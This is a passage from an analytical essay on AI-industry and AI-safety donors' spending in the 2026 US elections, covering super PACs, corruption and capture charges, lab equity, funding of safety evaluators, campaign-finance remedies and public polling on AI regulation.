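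Corruption in the narrow sense means exchanging money for an official act. Super PACs are an awkward way to do this, because the law bars them from coordinating with candidates. The charge better fits the gifts that some AI executives and companies made to President Trump's political operation. The Campaign Legal Center called fundraising for his second inauguration an "open invitation for corporate bribery". *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that Tools for Humanity, a start-up associated with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million days before the ceremony. Greg Brockman's $25 million went to the same committee. These gifts don't prove that anyone struck a bargain, but a president can do more for a donor than a new member of the House can. Nothing comparable is known about Public First's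 backers, though most of its money comes from people it has not named.

Both networks can be accused of unequal influence over voters. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that in some races AI-funded groups had spent more than the candidates they supported. It also described advertisements that were not about AI. One told Utah Republicans that President Trump had praised Representative Celeste Maloy, and another told Oregon Democrats that Representative Val Hoyle stood up to drug companies. The Nation (2026) made the same complaint about the "AI lobby" in general, and compared it to the pro-Israel group AIPAC. Such advertisements are hard to defend as a contribution to public debate, since voters learn nothing from them about the policy the donors want. Anthropic's gifts are an exception, because the company restricted them to educating the public about AI policy.

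A more serious charge against Leading the Future is that it controls who can run for office. By July, according to Citation Needed, it had spent about a third of its independent expenditures ($8 million) opposing Democrats and none opposing Republicans. That sum matches what it spent in the Bores primary. An attack that large can discourage other state legislators who have sponsored AI laws from running for Congress. But candidates who face Public First's money have a similar problem, as Nida Allam did in North Carolina and Bores's rivals did in the Democratic primary.

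This power matters especially in primaries, which usually decide who wins a safe seat. Larry Cohen (2025), in *The DNC Chair Proposes Major Reforms to Limit Big Money*, estimated that about 80% of House seats are safe for one party. Safety donors can say that their money helps keep candidates in the race whom the industry would otherwise drive out. That is true of Bores, and the money probably gave voters in his district a more genuine choice. But a few donors still decided which threatened candidates to support.

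### Do the critics treat both networks alike?

Critics who object to wealthy donors as such should object to both networks. The Campaign Legal Center comes closest to doing so. In a September 2026 study, it counts both Anthropic and the main donors to Leading the Future as "Big AI". The Center argues that their money drowns out other people's concerns, such as those of the 70% of Americans who, according to Gallup, would oppose a data centre in their area. It concludes that the rules allowing unlimited spending have turned American democracy into a plutocracy.

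Grouping these donors together makes sense if the concern is that an industry has too much influence over its own regulation, but it describes what they did less well. The study presents the group's $180 million as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates and compares it to the crypto industry's campaign against strict oversight. But Anthropic supports stricter oversight, and it had barred the use of its first gift in federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported months before the study came out. The $180 million probably includes Anthropic's gifts, since the study names the company as a donor, so some of it was probably not election money.

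The Campaign Legal Center's enforcement work has been less balanced. Its complaint to the FEC in May, described in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), names only super PACs in the Leading the Future network. This doesn't necessarily show bias, because the group may not have found similar conduct on the other side.

The criticism in Public Citizen's report applies mainly to Leading the Future. Claypool calculated that crypto, AI, technology and betting companies had spent $294 million on federal elections by the end of March 2026, or 57% of the $517 million spent by all corporations. He called super PACs "corporate supremacist" if they put their business backers' interests above any party or candidate. His tables list Leading the Future as one of these, with $50 million of its $75.1 million coming from corporations, but do not include Public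 First. He mentioned Anthropic briefly, for a $20 million pledge that was not in federal filings.

Much of this difference comes from how Claypool counted the money. Claypool included only gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs, as reported to the FEC. That excludes gifts from individuals and money given to a 501(c)(4), which together make up nearly all of Public First's funds. The totals also depend on whether a gift is classified as corporate or personal. Claypool attributed $50 million to the firm Andreessen Horowitz, while Citation Needed lists the same sum as $25 million from each founder. If that money counts as personal, most of Leading the Future's corporate funding disappears from the table, although the same people still control the money.

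Some activists openly favour one side. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress had chosen to track only Leading the Future because it had limited resources and saw Anthropic as "at least somewhat less evil". That is a reasonable way for a campaign group to set priorities, but it is a judgement about the donors' aims, so anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that the donor's cause is irrelevant.

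### What donors get from Congress

Many people believe that officials treat donors better than other citizens, but this is difficult to test. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors and politicians might meet often even if the money had no effect. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

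In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the representatives belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. Kalla and Broockman grouped the offices into small blocks with similar representatives and randomly chose one office from each block. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other offices received the same request, but it described the visitors as "local constituents".

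| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told the visitors were donors | Offices told they were constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The word "donors" made a meeting with someone senior three to five times as likely, though it did not make a meeting of any kind more likely. If the label had no effect, differences this large in access to senior officials would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the number of meetings was small. The percentages for representatives and chiefs of staff correspond to 8 offices out of 64 and 3 out of 127. The evidence was weaker for meetings with the representative in person, where a difference as large as the one found would occur by chance 7% of the time if the label had no effect.

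The experiment also provides little evidence about policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups of offices, and the House never voted on it. The emails did not say that the visitors had given to the representative they wanted to see. Kalla and Broockman suggested that an office might favour them in the hope of a future donation, or to stop them from giving to an opponent. If so, donors could gain access to politicians they had never given to.

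In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, they argued that if ordinary donors get this treatment, large donors must get much more. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and other evidence is mixed. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no sign that officials favoured donors. A records request is a weaker test, because the law requires a reply, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. The congressional experiment does support a concern about donors on both sides, since nothing in its design suggests that an office would respond only to opponents of regulation.

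### Capped donations from Anthropic's staff

A possible compromise is to accept political giving that is limited in size and publicly disclosed. Donations from AI lab staff to candidates meet both conditions. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. Of this, Bores received $186,000 and Scott Wiener, the legislator behind California's AI safety law, received more than $110,000. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth over $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

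Contribution caps make a difference. A person can give a candidate at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined, so it would take at least 27 people to give Bores $186,000, while one person could give a super PAC a hundred times that amount. Each of those 27 people also had to decide he was worth supporting, and campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200.

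But the caps limit what a donor can give to each candidate, not the donor's total. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the limit on what one person could give to all federal candidates combined. Transformer's figures imply that about 70 Anthropic employees had donated, at an average of more than $12,500 each. The three largest donors gave over $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, together nearly a third of the total. The median individual gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. Most Americans could not afford that, so capped giving still favours people with high incomes, though far less than super PACs do.

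Donations from employees of the same company are also a concern because they can have a combined effect without being coordinated. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens, and there is no evidence that the company directed them. But people who work at the same company, own its shares and discuss the same risks are likely to support the same candidates. A candidate who sees dozens of maximum donations from one company's employees may see them as a single source of money that she could lose all at once. Transformer noted that workers at Google and SpaceX gave millions in 2024, but those companies have many more employees, and their gifts were less concentrated on their own industry's concerns.

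Few egalitarians would object if nurses or teachers who share an employer supported the same candidates. AI lab employees differ mostly in their wealth. If 70 nurses gave $50 each, they would raise $3,500, about as much as one Anthropic employee's typical gift. Disclosure does not remove this advantage. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* argues that disclosing corporate money "does not create political equality", and the same applies to money from well-paid employees, although a much lower contribution cap would shrink their advantage considerably.

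Anthropic's own political committee raises the shared employer problem more directly. AnthroPAC, which the company announced in April, collects voluntary contributions from employees and can give them to candidates. By the time of Transformer's analysis, it had raised $119,019 but had not chosen any recipients. Unlike a super PAC, it is subject to contribution limits, but it combines employees' donations into gifts that carry the company's name, which makes them harder to describe as the private choices of individual citizens.

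### Would abstaining make things worse?

Safety donors can answer the charge of plutocracy with the counterweight argument. They can agree with Rawls about what a fair system looks like and still think that leaving the spending to the industry would move the country further from it.

The reply depends on what should be equal. Suppose 100,000 citizens each give $10 to candidates, $1 million in total, and 60% of the money goes to candidates who favour AI safeguards. An industry donor then spends $1 million against safeguards, and a safety donor spends $1 million for them.

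| Who spends | Share of money favouring safeguards | Share of money from ordinary citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 60% | 100% |
| Citizens and the industry donor | 30% | 50% |
| Citizens and both donors | 53% | 33% |

The second donor brings the balance between the two policies closer to what it was when only citizens were spending. But ordinary citizens now contribute a smaller share of the total, and two people instead of one can each spend 100,000 times as much as anyone else. In this example, safety donors may be right that they have made politics more balanced, but they would be wrong to claim that they have made citizens more equal.

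Political equality is mainly a relation between people, so it would be a mistake to treat balance between causes as a substitute for it.

Abstaining might still be the worse choice, and a donor who also supports limits on everyone has a good excuse for spending. But professing support is not enough. Claypool quotes Altman as saying he "would love to see money out of politics in general", although Altman's start-up had given MAGA Inc. $5 million.

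### Remedies that would bind both sides

Rules that apply to everyone avoid the problem of one side abstaining. Public Citizen and Move to Amend support the most far-reaching proposal, a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. An amendment could let Congress limit spending by both companies and individuals, but one that covered only corporations would leave the Brockmans free to spend as much as they liked.

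Congress could also try to cap gifts to super PACs, as the Abolish Super PACs Act, a bill Public Citizen recommends, aims to do. The right to make unlimited gifts comes from *SpeechNow*, an appeals court decision, so the Supreme Court could uphold a cap without reversing *Citizens United*. Under the $5,000 annual limit for ordinary political committees, Leading the Future's four main donors could have given it a combined $20,000 a year instead of $75 million, and Amodei's $1 million gift would have been limited to $5,000. Wealthy people could still buy advertisements themselves, because *Buckley* protects individuals' own spending.

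Public financing gives other people more money to spend. Seattle, for example, sends residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates in city elections. If a House district had a similar scheme, 80,000 residents, about a tenth of a typical district's population, would have to use all their vouchers to match the $8 million that Leading the Future spent in the Bores primary. Arizona tried a more direct response, giving publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spent heavily, but the Supreme Court struck this down in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011). Governments can therefore fund candidates' campaigns, but they cannot automatically increase that funding to offset a super PAC's spending.

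Political parties can act without waiting for Congress or the courts. On 23 November 2026 the Democratic National Committee, or DNC (2026), announced a Fair Campaign Practices Pledge for its 2028 presidential primary. Candidates must sign the pledge, published with the *2028 Democratic Primary Process* (2026), to take part in the party's 12 debates. According to Truthout's *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility*, the pledge forbids campaigns from asking super PACs or 501(c)(4)s to spend on their behalf. If such a group advertises for a candidate without her knowledge, whether on television, radio, billboards or the internet, or by mail, she must denounce it.

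Common Dreams' *'Expand Those Restrictions,' Says Sanders as DNC Requires 2028 Candidates to Denounce* reported that candidates must use a standard statement to denounce the spending, and that a campaign that authorised it must arrange a refund and prove that it did so. Campaigns can report suspected violations for the DNC to review, and candidates who don't comply lose their place in the debates until they do. The news site Libnanews noted that the pledge also covers ads against a candidate's rivals, but exempts ads that deal only with a policy issue or attack only a Republican.

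The pledge would apply equally to Leading the Future and Public First, since it depends on the type of group, whatever its cause. But it covers only the presidential primary, so it would not have affected the congressional races in which the two networks spent money in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked the party to extend it to House and Senate primaries. The exemption for issue advertising would also allow the kind of public education that Anthropic funds.

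The DNC acknowledges that it cannot stop outside groups from spending. CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race* predicted more scrutiny of the money rather than less money. Campaign advisers quoted in Mother Jones' *The DNC’s new super-PAC pledge has no teeth, and everyone knows it* (2026) expected that once one candidate ignored the pledge, the others would too. An earlier informal agreement among Democrats to reject super PACs fell apart in the 2020 primary, according to The Week's *What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?*

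Some Democrats oppose such limits for the same reason that safety donors give for not abstaining. They worry that the party would put itself at a disadvantage against Republicans, as *DNC chair takes steps to restrict corporate and dark money in 2028* reported (John, 2025). Limiting the pledge to the primary partly addresses this concern, because every candidate is a Democrat under the same rule. But in the general election, the nominee will have to decide whether to accept help from the groups she denounced during the primary.

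Larry Cohen proposed a stronger version, based on the "People's Pledge" that Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown signed in their 2012 Senate race. Under the pledge, a candidate who benefited from outside advertising had to donate campaign funds to charity. This penalty matters because candidates value their own funds, which they can spend as they choose, more than outside advertising. But a hostile group could drain a candidate's funds by advertising in her favour. Warren and Brown could rely on each other to keep the agreement, which would be harder in a presidential primary with up to 20 candidates on the debate stage.

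## The industry donors' defence, and whether a donor's financial interest matters

Industry donors reject the premise behind all these remedies, that large-scale political spending is a problem. They see it as ordinary political participation by people whose businesses the law will affect. Some of their allies add that safety donors also have a financial interest and hide it behind warnings about catastrophe.

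### Speech, growth and China

The free-speech defence relies on *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court held that independent spending does not corrupt, that the government may not favour some speakers over others, and that voters are entitled to hear from companies and judge their arguments for themselves. The Court overruled *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), which had let states restrict corporate election spending on the grounds that a company's wealth does not reflect public support for its ideas. The majority replied that the same reasoning would let a government silence newspapers, since most of them also belong to companies.

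Massachusetts once banned companies from spending money on referendums unless the question materially affected their business. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), but even Massachusetts had assumed that a company with a stake in the result should be free to speak. On this view, an AI company's financial interest in AI law is a reason to listen to it.

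The industry donors have a good argument that does not depend on the Constitution. If officials could decide which donors may speak based on their motives, they would probably use that power against their critics. But the argument applies equally to Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone who relies on it can criticise what safety donors want, but cannot also claim that those donors have no right to spend money on politics.

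In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States, or delay the benefits of AI, as well as the people who support those policies. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, made the same case in CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. He expected AI to bring growth and jobs, but called it "a race with China" that the United States could lose by adopting the wrong policies.

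The objection to state laws is that a company operating nationally might have to follow fifty different sets of rules. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied against state AI safety rules, arguing that they could hold back innovation, according to The Spokesman-Review. In November 2025, Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a single national policy. Nathan Leamer, who leads its advocacy arm, claimed there was "broad public demand" for one (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025).

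Some people outside the industry also want a single standard. *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, agreed that Congress should replace the patchwork of state laws on AI developers, but only as part of a federal safety law. It objected to "bulldozing state protections without anything to replace them". Transformer reported that Public First accuses Leading the Future of wanting to do that, and of using the federal standard as cover for fighting regulation outright. A donor who cared only about uniformity would accept a strict federal law as readily as a lenient one. Leading the Future's opposition to rules that "unduly" constrain developers suggests that it also cares about leniency.

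The two best-known state safety laws are also more alike than the word "patchwork" implies. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws now apply to the same companies and define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But both states can let developers follow a suitable federal reporting rule instead. The patchwork argument is stronger against the hundreds of other AI bills that Pigman noted in dozens of states, since these cover many subjects and may not exempt small firms.

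Industry donors also claim a right to defend themselves against rules written by people they consider ideologues. Particle's *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move* reports that Leading the Future called Alex Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, ideological and harmful to American competitiveness. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who supports the network, told CNBC that "crazy populists" could "break all of this", Pigman reported. Companies know things about AI that legislators need to hear, and nobody should expect them to stay silent while others decide how they must operate.

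But Bores is an odd example of an ideologue. He used to work for Palantir, the software company Lonsdale co-founded, and he introduced the amendment that softened his own law. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it. A penalty of that size seems unlikely to decide a race with China, though the industry can reasonably worry that stricter laws will follow.

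### The charge of regulatory capture

The industry's main countercharge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, Fortune (2025) reported.

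Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, made the charge more fully in *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, published by RealClearMarkets. He argued that audits, licences and other compliance costs shut out smaller companies, so strict regulation protects Anthropic from competition more than it slows the company down.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of how this can happen, argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. The large company may support the law despite the cost because the law gets rid of a competitor.

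This mechanism requires a cost that falls on small companies as well as large ones, which the state laws largely avoid imposing. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a few companies can afford to do. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

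Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. They must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules, up to $1 million per violation. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under the law.

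New York uses the same thresholds. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also makes large developers register with the state and share the cost of the office that oversees them. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

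Sacks's complaint about start-ups therefore does not apply to either law. But Anthropic can still gain an advantage over other large companies. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. A law requiring this work adds little for a company that already does it, while competitors that have done less must catch up. The protection for start-ups could also shrink, because California will review its definitions every year from 2027, and its legislature expects smaller companies may eventually need regulation too.

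Mandatory testing would cost large laboratories more. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations. It listed the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

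Anthropic's plan is an unusual request for a company trying to escape regulation. It would let the government stop a company from releasing a model, which the evaluator OpenAI has proposed could not do, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But the plan could still protect the current leaders. Its spending threshold would cover a new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue, and a delay in testing could hurt that laboratory much more than Anthropic, which could keep selling its existing models. Anthropic may also have risked little by proposing the plan, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

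Chip export controls are the measure that most clearly serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company wants tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures would mainly burden Chinese laboratories, which compete with every American one. They would also reduce American chipmakers' sales and could deprive American start-ups of cheap Chinese models to build on. Anthropic defends the controls on national security grounds. That argument may be right, but the controls would protect its business either way.

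| Measure | Large American laboratories | Small American rivals | Foreign competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Bear most of the cost, though less if they already publish safety plans | Few duties or none, and no civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | Same thresholds, but the states would find it harder to enforce the rules |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Bear the cost, delays and penalties | Exempt until they train large models and spend or earn enough | Depends on whether the law covers models sold from abroad |
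| Chip export controls and curbs on distillation | Gain from weaker foreign competition | May gain access to chips but lose cheap Chinese models | Bear most of the cost |

A policy can help a company and still be good for the public, so these benefits do not show that Anthropic has captured anyone. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed that anyone alleging capture should show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. Nobody has shown this for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The case for capture is weakest on the damage to start-ups that Sacks emphasised, and strongest on export controls, which he did not mention.

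Carpenter and Moss also pointed out that capture can weaken regulation as well as strengthen it. Companies may try to remove rules that protect the public, or to stop the government from enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss called this "corrosive" capture. Leading the Future would be an example if the rules it prefers turned out to be too weak. Its donors deny that those rules would be too weak, but their financial interest is more straightforward than Anthropic's. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and Greg Brockman helped to found one, and lighter rules would directly lower those companies' costs. Anthropic gains from the disclosure and testing rules only if they hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

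### What lab equity is worth

Many donors on both sides own lab equity, meaning shares or options in companies that develop frontier AI. Founders and early investors hold large stakes, and ordinary employees receive shares as part of their pay. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so each stake would be worth about $6.8 billion.

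With that much at stake, no one can infer a donor's motive from a donation, because someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe might make the same gift as someone who cared only about money. If a law raised Anthropic's value by 1%, each founder would gain about $68 million. A $1 million gift like Amodei's would then pay for itself if it made the law 1.5 percentage points more likely to pass. The same calculation applies to Brockman's shares in OpenAI and laws that would help OpenAI.

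Anthropic's founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer put the combined value of these pledges at $37.8 billion if Anthropic went public at its February valuation. That estimate is out of date. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reported in October that Forbes put co-founder Tom Brown's fortune at $15.5 billion. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock and the other founders own similar amounts, the pledges are now worth about $87 billion in total.

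Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) gave a much broader estimate of well over $100 billion in shares pledged to philanthropy at OpenAI and Anthropic together. That is plausible if the founders' pledges alone are worth $87 billion, but it assumes that both companies go public above their latest valuations. The Forbes figures are firmer because they describe particular people's stakes, though they are still estimates of private holdings. None of these numbers is a forecast of political spending. Transformer noted that the Giving What We Can pledge, which many Anthropic employees have probably signed, is not legally binding. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years.

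Until a company lists its shares, its employees have few chances to sell them. In February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth, but Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. After a listing, employees usually have to wait several months to sell on the stock market. They can then donate the after-tax proceeds to candidates or super PACs.

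They could also donate their shares directly. A donor who gives shares to a charity avoids capital gains tax and can claim a deduction, but charities may not support candidates. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), which may support candidates within limits, are not deductible, but the donor still avoids capital gains tax. In 2021 the businessman Barre Seid gave his electronics company to a conservative 501(c)(4), which sold it for about $1.6 billion. An employee of an AI laboratory could do the same with their shares, anonymously.

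Even if the founders gave the promised 80% only to charities that stay out of elections, they would have a lot of money left for politics. Brown would keep a fifth of his estimated fortune, worth about $3.1 billion before tax, which is roughly 40 times what Leading the Future raised from outside donors.

Not all of this money will support AI safeguards. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April, while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Shultz found that Brown's earlier gifts had gone to Democrats, starting with $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, and called the change a conveniently timed rebrand. The couple may have changed their minds, but it is hard to separate a shareholder's politics from the company's needs.

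New York's new ownership rules will do little to identify these shareholders. A privately owned developer must tell the state who owns at least 5% of it, so founders with 1.8% each would not be named. Once a developer goes public, it only has to name owners of 50% or more.

### Who pays the overseers

The capture charge is more worrying when it is applied to the organisations that check whether AI companies' safety claims are true. Many of these are nonprofits that depend on donations, and AI employees may soon be among their largest donors.

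Anthropic's revised safety policy, published in February 2026, recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing, Transformer reported. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety research and the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed its funding in the article.

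A donor's financial interest could skew the advice Congress receives even if the donor pressures no one. Suppose one group tests models and suggests improvements, and another calls for a halt to development. Employees of an AI company who think its work is valuable will tend to support the first group, which can then hire more staff and publish more research. After a few years, most of the experts available to advise Congress might share the company's view of which safeguards are reasonable, even if each of them is honest. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, though her accusation does not establish why the funder turned her down.

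Some organisations have tried to protect their independence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This stated rule would still allow gifts from many other employees with valuable shares, though METR said its usual practice is stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large laboratories. Several other safety nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from laboratory employees.

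The state laws do not fill this gap. They require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but not who funds those evaluators. New York's own oversight office is also funded by AI companies, but their payments are compulsory, so a company cannot stop paying after a critical finding. If Congress adopted mandatory testing, a levy like New York's would protect the testers much better than relying on employees' donations.

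### Would an unselfish motive make the spending legitimate?

Even if a safety donor owned no shares in AI companies and wanted only to prevent a disaster, several philosophers who study philanthropy would object to how much power that donor had over other people.

Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power, and that the public should examine it rather than simply be grateful for it. A foundation does not need votes or customers to keep operating. But Reich thought foundations could help a democracy by paying for long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. This argument could justify funding research into AI risks that may take years to appear, since officials can examine the results and reject them. It is a much weaker justification for campaign spending, which influences who those officials are.

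In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings objected to the unequal relationships that even helpful gifts can create. Donors may act paternalistically, substituting their own judgement for other people's in matters that concern those people's lives. A safety donor who thinks voters worry too little about AI can pay for public education to try to change their minds, or can help elect sympathetic candidates with advertisements about something else, which bypasses voters' opinions of AI without changing them.

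Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) argues that citizens should settle certain questions together. If a rich donor settles one for them, citizens lose control over their common affairs, even if they like the result. The rules for AI, which could affect everyone's work and safety, seem a clear example. On this view, a donor's good intentions cannot replace the consent of the people who have to live with the rules.

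Safety donors can reply that using public power for private profit is a separate and worse wrong. Nobody should be able to buy a seat as a judge, but a judge who bought his seat and then ruled on his own lawsuit would be worse than one who only bought the seat. An unselfish donor is like the judge who only bought the seat, because he is not enriching himself but still has power that his motive does not entitle him to.

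The reply helps only donors who do not stand to profit, and intentions are hard to verify. Trust law deals with a similar problem by looking at interests instead. A trustee who buys property from the trust without permission generally breaks the rules even if he paid a fair price and meant well, because courts do not want to guess at his motives. By that standard, Anthropic, its shareholding employees and the main donors to Leading the Future all have a conflict of interest. Michael Cohen, who works at a university, is much less open to the charge. Anthropic's conflict over export controls is as direct as that of an investor who wants lighter rules for his own companies. Its conflict over the disclosure and testing rules is milder, because those rules would impose costs on it.

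Industry donors can answer that voters know an AI investor wants AI companies to do well and can treat his advertisements with suspicion, while a donor who claims to be saving humanity may get more trust than he deserves. Such a donor may also be less willing to compromise. This is a fair warning about safety donors, but voters can discount an investor's advertisement for self-interest only if they know he paid for it.

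The founders' pledges weaken their personal motive for profit, because someone who gives away 80% of his fortune keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar. But he normally still chooses who receives the other 80 cents, so a law that raised Anthropic's share price would give the founders more money to direct towards the research, institutions and causes they prefer. Giving the money away would answer much of the complaint about greed, but it would leave the founders with considerable power, which was the main concern of Reich, Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman.

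## Whether popular support makes the spending legitimate

Safety donors also answer complaints about their power by saying they use it to get voters what they already want. Brad Carson cites polling in which more than 80% of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety, and says voter sentiment is on Public First's side, according to the Los Angeles Times. If he is right, safety money helps a majority get its way against a minority backed by industry money, which would be a real difference even though both networks depend on a few rich people.

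### What voters told pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough; 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. The Los Angeles Times was still citing the 58% in 2026 without a date, though Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) traced it to the 2024 survey. In June and July 2026, 68% of the 1,320 adults surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the government had done "too little" about AI.

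Carson's figure seems to come from a Gallup poll published in September 2025. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that 80% of adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Someone happy with the existing rules could agree with that, so the result is better evidence that people oppose removing rules than that they want new ones.

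Questions about harm are even more sensitive to wording. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. About 6 in 10 said so in the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters in the last two weeks of the campaign, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). NBC co-sponsored the AP poll, so the two results may not be independent. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a similar majority in October.

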